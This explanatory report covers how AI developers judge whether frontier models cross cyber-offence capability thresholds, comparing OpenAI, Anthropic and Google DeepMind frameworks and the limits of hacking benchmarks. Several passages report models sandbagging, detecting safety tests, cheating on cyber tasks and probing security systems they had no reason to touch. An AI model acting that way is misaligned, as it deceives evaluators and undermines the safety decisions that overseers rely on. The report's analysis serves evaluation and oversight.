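# Shared methods for judging whether an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

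## Capability thresholds and the decisions that depend on them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised to put stronger safeguards around a model. Examples include helping someone make a biological weapon and breaking into computer systems. Developers publish their thresholds and the matching safeguards in a frontier safety framework ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). When a new model is nearly ready, someone has to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or may have. This decision, called the threshold determination, affects whether the public gets the model, in what form and how soon. It is usually made by the developer, which also wrote the threshold and ran the tests.

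The idea took its present shape in September 2023, when METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what such a policy should contain: the abilities that would make further development unsafe, the protections needed against them, tests that would give early warning, a readiness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, hoped to satisfy both people who feared advanced AI and people who thought the fear premature, because development would halt if tests found something alarming, but not before. As METR acknowledged, this works only if the tests are accurate. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient.

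Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's most notable promise, which was to pause scaling up models or delay their release whenever their abilities outpaced the company's safety procedures. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Governments took up the idea at the same time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), written for the first international AI safety summit, recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one.

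In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model. The text gave them considerable discretion, since they had to consider outside evaluators' results only "as appropriate" and could define thresholds by ability, estimated risk or other factors. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

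### Why cyber-offence is the main case

A security engineer auditing a web browser and a criminal trying to break into it both search the code for a flaw and write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to get in. The engineer then reports the flaw, while the criminal uses it to attack. A flaw that the browser's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and a model that finds zero-days is valuable to both people. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the same progress can strengthen defence and speed up attack.

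A developer that suppresses a model's hacking ability also takes it away from defenders, so the practical decision is who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public but gave it to a coalition including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with $100 million in usage credits, to find and patch flaws in their own systems and in widely used free software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements, not from special training. Any company that makes its models better at programming may therefore reach a cyber threshold without trying to.

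Biology has the same double use, since knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps medical research. But hacking is easier to test directly. A tester can safely let a model break into a computer set up for the purpose and see at once whether the attempt worked, while nobody can safely do the equivalent with a pathogen.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A determination comes near the end of a chain of reasoning that starts with a feared harm, such as a long regional power outage. A threat model describes who could cause the harm, what they would attack, and the steps they would take. For example, a moderately skilled criminal gang might use an AI model to find a zero-day in a grid operator's software. The developer uses the threat model to set a threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws of that kind without expert guidance. Testers then give the AI model tasks that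 stand in for this ability, and the developer decides whether it has crossed the threshold. That decision determines the safeguards, so a mistake at any step carries through to them.

Developers are often vague about the harm their capability thresholds are meant to prevent. OpenAI does define severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nonetheless gave the company 20% for defining the risk it would tolerate, because OpenAI had not explicitly tied its thresholds to that definition of harm. Without that link, it is hard to tell whether a threshold is too high to prevent the harm.

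Threat models go wrong when they don't specify the attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that companies often don't state whether they have a novice or an expert in mind. A model that needs skilled steering may be useless to an unskilled gang but very useful to an intelligence service, and a test without an expert user will miss the second danger. Companies may also lack the information they need, because detailed knowledge of hostile groups is often secret. In addition, testers look only for the attacks they have thought of.

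The threshold also needs a baseline for comparison. Many frameworks use earlier AI models or whatever is already freely available, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that this can gradually normalise danger, because each model passes if it adds only a little to the last. Comparing the model with what people can do without AI avoids this problem. The 2023 UK document also suggested a lower buffer threshold to guard against overshooting, so that the developer acts before a model reaches the level of concern.

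Capability tests are proxies, and their construct validity is the degree to which they measure the ability they are supposed to measure. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found that performance varies greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area does not show that a model is weak in the others. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives this as a reason for tests to cover every step in the threat model. Tests can also reach saturation, when success rates are so high that they no longer show how much further a model's ability extends. The institute saw success rates near 100% from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its collection of narrow hacking exercises, which run to 12 hours.

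Even good test results seldom settle on their own whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK document aims for agreement among observers, but says that a fixed list of observations is unlikely to detect every risk reliably. It therefore also allows for expert forecasts and surprises in exploratory testing, and two honest people can disagree about the same evidence when these are included. A developer may also reach an intermediate verdict, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it could not rule out that its model Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold.

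Safeguards come last, and they protect against different things. In METR's example of a model that could help terrorists with biology, the developer must not deploy the model if it cannot prevent misuse by users, and must not build more like it if it cannot prevent theft. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5%, so other layers of protection had to stop the remaining attempts, roughly one in twelve. Because safeguards can fall short, the UK document recommended reassessing the remaining risk once they are in place.

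### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which is separate from what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results of both kinds. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of ability in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a test of tendency, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks alongside tempting security systems that they had no legitimate reason to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model, went after those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

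The most common format for testing cyber-offence is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a string of characters in a target computer, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the string. A program can score the task.

A model's test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. More computing power alone can change the results. For the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security firm Irregular let models work far longer than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

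A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can act as well as answer. In the best-known example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a classic memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a better scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

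A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on that task, even if it could write one. Safeguards-off testing avoids this by disabling the model's refusals and misuse filters. OpenAI partly did this with Astra, reporting exploit results from the version it offers for defensive security work rather than the one ordinary users get. The underlying ability matters because an attacker may bypass the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them.

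### Showing that a model lacks an ability

If a model breaks into a test machine, it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a result as a lower bound. A failed attempt doesn't set an upper bound, because the tester may have used a weak prompt, a poor scaffold or too small a budget, and someone else may succeed later.

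Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the strength of a result as evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the ability than if it lacks it. A ratio of 1 is no evidence. If a procedure reports false successes with probability ε, a reproduced success has a ratio of 1/ε, so an error rate of 5% gives a ratio of 20. For an ability that a model rarely displays, a failure has a ratio close to 1.

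Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain task on each independent attempt. It will fail ten attempts in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A model without the ability will always fail all ten, so ten failures are very weak evidence that a model lacks it. An attacker can also keep trying. The AI Security Institute's long runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a hundred attempts cost about $1,000 and have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

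Clean results are useful evidence when the behaviour being tested for is common enough. Kaur's main calculation concerns how often a model gives harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, that result favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by nearly 14 to 1. If the rates being compared are ten times smaller, 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1.

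There is also no obvious point at which a tester has tried hard enough. The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Barnett and Thiergart propose that, at least for misuse by people, the tester need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the ability. That looks achievable against amateurs. It is doubtful against a state with its own specialists, and a tester can hardly confirm it because nobody outside knows how good those specialists are.

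An argument that a model lacks an ability therefore has to address how well the testers looked for it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls for a record of the elicitation, an independent review of the transcripts, and further training on the task in case the model is underperforming on purpose. The paper concedes that such training might still miss a hidden ability, and gives no evidence for its assumption that it would not. The worry has become less theoretical because OpenAI now says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

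Successes need checking too. Astra's perfect score could have come from seeing the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A successful model may also have cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British institute looked for cheating on cyber tasks in five leading models and found it in all five. But a tester can inspect a suspicious success and run it again, while a failure leaves much less to inspect.

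### The developer's interest in the verdict

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves room for judgement, and the company making the decision has money at stake because finding that the model has crossed is expensive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group, and warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

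Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards after customers complained about refusals, and told users to expect 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and needed to convince investors that they were growing fast and regulators that they were careful.

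Companies may also have an incentive to say that their models are dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) observes that companies volunteer alarming stories in their system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. It suggests that the fear works as advertising, because a product too dangerous to release must be powerful. This is a conjecture about motive, whereas the burdens of a "crossed" verdict are documented. Still, it is reason not to assume that a company announcing bad news about its own model is telling the plain truth. The two incentives do not cancel out, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell which was stronger.

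A developer both writes its framework and decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold in it. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026, while still assessing Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. The timing is awkward because the company was revising the standard against which it judges its own product, though there may be excellent reasons to update an old document.

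### Standardising and independent checking

Public discussion often confuses two proposed remedies, standardisation and independent checking. Standardisation means that everyone measures capabilities with the same tasks, budgets and reporting rules. Independent checking means that a third-party evaluator, someone other than the developer, runs the tests or reviews the evidence.

A developer can run a shared benchmark without outsiders, as OpenAI did when it ran ExploitBench on Astra. Other companies can run the same benchmark and compare scores, but they have to trust that OpenAI put as much effort into the test as they did, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

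Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on the firm's own test suites. On one of them, FrontierCyber, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite, improving on GPT-5.6 Sol in every group except Elite. These results provide a second opinion from outside the company that developed the model, but they do not give evaluators a shared scale. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so even within the suite the labels do not match how difficult the tasks were for this model, and another evaluator may define "Hard" differently.

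A common test does not stop a developer that prefers a low score from making a half-hearted attempt at elicitation. An outside evaluator with private methods removes that temptation, but its verdict on one company's model may not be comparable with a rival evaluator's verdict on another's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, fears that people are discussing auditing before there is anything for an auditor to check, since companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk. Cotra is writing about loss of human control over AI, where methods are much less settled than in hacking, but in both areas an auditor needs a definite claim to check, so it makes sense to develop those claims first, as she implies.

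AI companies have moved faster on giving outside evaluators access to their models than on developing a shared method for testing them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders from those two companies and Google were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. Such a body could provide both a common method and an outside tester, though its independence would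 depend on who pays for it and who appoints its staff.

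## How developers' frameworks define a cyber threshold

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind's has one. Anthropic's main safety policy has none, although the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High level and a Critical level above it. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. A model is Critical if, when equipped with tools and working "without human intervention", it can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and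 carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when a user gives it "only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI promises to have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. The text dates from April 2025. OpenAI was already rewriting it when it judged Astra to be Critical in September 2026, but still used this definition.

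In December 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level, so the label covers a wide range of ability.

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its cyber threshold Cyber uplift level 1. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from AI, which Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The April 2026 version also added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe risks. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,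 and models that might escape human control, but not hacking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one is for automated research. Hacking may be missing because the policy is limited to what Anthropic calls catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal requirements, so a cyber rule could exist elsewhere. But Anthropic does not mention adding or removing a cyber threshold in its notes on the policy's revisions since February, so no threshold in this policy seems to have required it to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, as it did.

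### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The February rewrite removed the unconditional promise to pause that Anthropic originally made. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

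Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. An April revision added that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions listed required controls for each level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a strong argument.

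| Framework | Cyber threshold | Tests named | Who decides | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: exploits zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | No particular cyber test; automated tests with preset scores, then expert study if needed | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | "When available and feasible", if OpenAI thinks the model warrants deeper testing |
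| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | None for cyber | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of risk reports, compulsory only in narrow cases |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Uplift sufficient for additional expected harm at severe scale | No particular cyber test; "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds | An internal "governance function" | Outside experts "as needed" |

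Insiders make the decision at all three companies. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April revision as an improvement overall, but criticises its new governance section as thin and the company's continued reliance on its own judgement. Anthropic gives the fullest description of a suitable outside reviewer, who should be expert, have no financial interest in the company, and not depend on its approval. However, Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model exceptional only at hacking would not trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can ask for one at any time.

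### Taking OpenAI's Critical definition apart

Some of the definition is easy to test. A tester can find out whether an exploit is functional by running it. A tester can also establish whether a flaw is a zero-day, though this takes longer because they have to search existing disclosures and ask the software's maintainers.

The condition "without human intervention" is hard to apply because, although testers can log everything a person types, they have to decide which actions count as interventions. Somebody has to choose the target, install the tools and decide when to stop. No model could ever qualify if these counted, but if they didn't, a tester could steer the model a good deal just by pointing it at a promising piece of code. In a plain-language explanation of the threshold in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". This is a looser condition,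 because a person could guide some of the steps and the model would still meet it. The explanation also left out "all severity levels" and "critical", although OpenAI gave the full definition further down the same page.

Security specialists rate flaws by how much damage they could do. OpenAI presumably uses "all severity levels" to mean that a model must be able to exploit even the worst flaws. Taken literally, the phrase also requires a model to exploit minor flaws, so one that could exploit only the worst would not qualify. Testers could check whether a model meets either definition, provided that OpenAI said which it meant and named the rating scale.

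The framework gives no number for "many", so no test can establish whether a model has met that condition. A tester can report that a model broke into six systems out of twenty, but cannot tell whether six is enough. It is also unclear what counts as one system. A flaw in a popular browser exposes every computer that runs it, which could be counted as a single system or a very large number of them.

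A hardened system has protections beyond the ordinary ones, such as the latest security updates and a sandbox that isolates the browser from the rest of the machine. A tester can list these protections, but the framework doesn't set a standard for how much protection a system needs to count as hardened. The High definition uses "reasonably hardened" targets and the Critical one uses "hardened" targets, so the boundary between the two levels depends partly on how a tester interprets "reasonably".

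The "real-world critical systems" criterion is hard to test directly because testers may not attack a working power station. They have to use a copy, or attack ordinary software that important organisations also use. OpenAI's explanation of the threshold mentions military and industrial systems, but the expert assessments it cited for Astra used a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. I think it is reasonable to call these critical because so much else depends on them, but that classification rests on argument rather than measurement.

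The definition also doesn't specify a success rate or a budget. Two assessors could therefore agree on what every adjective in it means and still disagree about whether a model that rarely succeeds is Critical.

For the novel-attack half, a tester can check the prompt to see whether the model received only a general goal, and use a simulated network to see whether it completed the attack. Novelty is much harder to establish, because almost any attack combines known techniques in some new way. OpenAI's two examples are attacks that use new zero-days and new methods of command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs machines already taken over. This half doesn't include the words "many" or "critical", so a model could meet it with a narrower set of successes.

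### Google DeepMind's definition

Google DeepMind avoids most of these puzzles by defining its threshold in terms of harm, but harm is harder for testers to observe. Testers can measure uplift by comparing how well people attack a system with and without the model. Whether that uplift is "sufficient" depends on the expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would use a model that raises each group's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%, and a successful attack costs $50 million. The additional expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $500 million. If only 100 groups would use the model, the additional expected harm falls to $50 million. A capability evaluation helps estimate the rise from 1% to 2%, but the number of groups and the cost of an attack must be estimated from other sources. The published threshold gives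 no figure for any of the three.

The wording does have the clear advantage of covering a model that makes human hackers much more dangerous without replacing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's High level requires automation and could miss such a model. The objection is a little too strong, because OpenAI introduces its two kinds of automation with the word "including", which leaves room for other ways of removing a bottleneck. The same commentary said that the Critical level sounded extremely high, but less than 17 months after publishing the definition, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level.

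Google DeepMind's threshold has a fixed baseline, but the company compares its model with others when it chooses safeguards. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, provided that it announces the change and keeps stronger protections than the rival.

### One model under three frameworks

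A model that reliably writes working exploits for publicly known flaws but seldom finds new ones would be useful to criminals, because many organisations are slow to install security updates.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model is probably High because it removes a bottleneck, writing exploits by hand. However, OpenAI's second example of High requires automated discovery as well as exploitation, and this model is poor at discovery. It is probably not Critical, since known flaws are of little use against fully updated systems. But here too, "seldom" has to be given a number. If the model finds a usable zero-day in 1% of attempts, then 1,000 attempts on hardened systems should produce about ten, and OpenAI would have to decide whether ten counts as many.

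Google DeepMind's published framework supports either verdict, depending on how much harm the company expects. If it expected many unskilled attackers to use the exploits against out-of-date hospital and factory computers, the model could reach Cyber uplift level 1 without finding a zero-day. The model might stay below that level if the company expected defenders to use it to speed up their updates.

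Anthropic's policy would not classify the model. The company might describe the model's hacking ability in a system card and restrict access, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, but no threshold in the policy would require it to do either. The same test results could lead to mandatory safeguards at one company, a debate about expected harm at another, and a discretionary choice at Anthropic.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

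In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the company. They scored each developer on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement, then weighted the criteria to produce an overall percentage.

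Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not making promises that a competitor has already made. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. It was narrowest in risk analysis, which includes thresholds, where the best practices would have earned only 39%.

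In the study's ideal framework, when an indicator of risk reaches a measurable level, a safeguard must reach a measurable level too. For example, a developer might promise that once a model solves 30% of a given set of hacking tasks, its filters will block 99% of a given set of malicious requests. The developer would also have to show why that pairing keeps the risk tolerable. But the researchers found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

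The cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no numbers, and neither framework names the cyber test that would show whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level, but its framework does not list them.

The percentages reflect whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and they took their standard from industries with decades of practice. The grades predate Anthropic's February rewrite and Google DeepMind's April revision. Because the grades cover every kind of risk, a high total is weak evidence of how well a framework addresses hacking.

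### The dispute over numbers

Tests go out of date, which gives developers a serious reason to leave scores out of their frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance. It explained that such tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Tests can go out of date within months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios. If OpenAI had set its High cyber threshold at 50% that August, a model would have crossed it by November, before the company treated any model as High.

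That example can also support the other side. A 50% mark might have been too low, or OpenAI might have made its judgement too late. Without a published mark, outsiders have no reason to ask about either possibility.

Companies have reason to revise scores that go out of date, and they can revise a published score as easily as a private one. OpenAI already fixes its indicative thresholds before testing. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level, and may move them if it decides that the model is still far from that level. Moving them may be sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a change is justified or merely convenient unless they can see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

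Another objection to fixed scores is that developers can game them by testing half-heartedly or by stopping work on a model just short of the pass mark. Keeping the pass mark secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer still knows it, and makes the gaming harder to notice. The test questions must stay out of training data, but a company can keep them private and still publish the pass mark. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. This would distort an expert's overall judgement as well as a numerical score, since both rely on the same results.

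Precise promises also let people see when a company breaks them. In a review of its first year under its 2023 policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work, and dropped the numerical margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. Those reasons are plausible, but the changes also left the company with fewer promises that people could check.

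Even a numerical threshold requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is far more exact than any of the cyber thresholds. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that models that would normally improve ninefold in a year by a certain measure improve 81-fold instead. But someone still has to decide whether AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

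The developers are right that a score should not automatically decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this does not justify leaving scores out of their frameworks. A company could publish a dated cutoff score for each cyber test before running it on a new model, and promise to explain in writing any decision that a model scoring above the cutoff has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI's internal procedure is already close to this. Its advisory group may clear a model that stays below the indicative thresholds, and can ask for deeper study when the evidence is unclear. If OpenAI published those thresholds, outsiders could see when the group needed to explain its decision.

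## Tests on single hacking tasks and on real software

Before a company can publish a cutoff score, it needs a test that gives meaningful scores. Tests of hacking ability have three main designs. In a capture-the-flag task, the model attacks a target that contains a flaw the tester planted. In an exploit-building test, the model receives details of a real, publicly known flaw and must write a program that exploits it. In a test on current software, the model receives a real phone or database and a goal, and not even the tester knows whether there is a way in. Success is stronger evidence of real hacking ability when the test is closer to a real attack, but such tests also make it harder to grade attempts and compare models.

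### Capture-the-flag tasks

The tester builds a small target, such as a website with a faulty login page, and hides a string that the model can reach by exploiting the fault. A program then checks the model's answer. The string is too long to guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model got in. Grading takes almost no effort, and the tester can repeat each task many times. The tester also knows that every task has a solution, so a failure cannot be due to an impossible target.

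Testers usually rate these tasks by how hard people find them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year at apprentice level to more than ten years at expert level. Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, uses the time the first human team took to solve each one. These times range from 2 minutes to about 25 hours, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

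A task that most human teams fail may be easier for a model, so it is not necessarily near the limit of what the model can do. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in live competitions. The model solved one cryptography task in 35 minutes. Only 32 of 368 teams solved it, in a median time of almost six hours. The teams' times run from when the organisers published the task, so they include time spent on other things.

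GPT-5 finished 25th of the 368 teams in that competition, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. The organisers had written the tasks for the event, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The researchers did help it a little by sometimes showing it an error message after a wrong solution. A live contest gives a clear comparison with people, but only once, because solutions may be widely available online by the time the next model is ready.

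Capture-the-flag tasks leave out much of the work of a real attack. The tester chooses a small target and guarantees that it contains a usable flaw, whereas an attacker may have to search millions of lines of code that contain none. The tasks usually have no defender either. AISI acknowledges that even its expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, so a model that solves them may still fail to combine those skills in a long attack on a company's network.

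### Saturation at expert level

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, they completed half on average. Progress was faster on the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI averaged each model's results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

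Better testing can account for part of such a rise. In a separate experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, much less than the rise from zero to 73%. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed.

A score of 73% leaves some room for improvement, but less than it seems to. If the model always solves 73% of the tasks and never solves the rest, testers can still use the unsolved tasks to measure progress. If it instead has a 73% chance of solving each task, it will solve any given task within three independent attempts 98% of the time, so an attacker who can retry would gain little from a better model. Both cases produce the same average, so testers need to publish results for each task.

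Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short hacking tasks, illustrate the problem with scores near the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both, so the test cannot show how much better than Sol it is at either. On evading detection, the two models scored 51% and 52%. Averaging all three skills would combine two in which the test can no longer measure improvement with one in which scores barely changed.

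A saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, which may be enough for a low capability threshold. But developers cannot use it to determine whether the model has reached a higher one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and another benchmark, CVE-Bench, both of which it had used to assess the High threshold. By then, OpenAI was assessing whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and neither test could help with that.

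New tests may not stay useful for long. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, a firm that attacks its clients' systems to test them, said his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 Slater's team considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater has a commercial reason to say so, but OpenAI had a similar experience with SRE-Bench, which it used for the first time on Astra. In this test, models must work out how programs function without seeing the source code, and they must meet all six objectives to solve a task. Astra solved 88% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

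### Building exploits for known flaws

Exploit-building tests use flaws that researchers found in real software and maintainers have since fixed. The model receives the vulnerable version, a description of the flaw and often the fix itself. It must then turn the flaw into an attack, ideally one that achieves arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any commands on the target. This threat is realistic because criminals can study a published fix and attack people who have not yet installed it.

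ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, contains 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's safeguards against false successes. For the lower achievements, the program also runs the attack on the repaired version of V8 and checks that the behaviour differs. For the higher ones, it sets the exploit a fresh challenge and repeats the run with the computer's memory arranged differently, so an answer copied from an earlier run fails. Another program scans the transcripts for cheating.

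Partial credit makes the test useful for weaker models, but it can mislead readers. A model that completes 8 of the 16 steps on every flaw scores 50% without producing a complete exploit. OpenAI also combines five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any attempt achieves code execution. A model with a 40% chance of success on each attempt would get full marks on about 92% of the flaws. Combining attempts is a sensible way to measure what a persistent attacker could do, but a model can get a perfect score without succeeding on every attempt.

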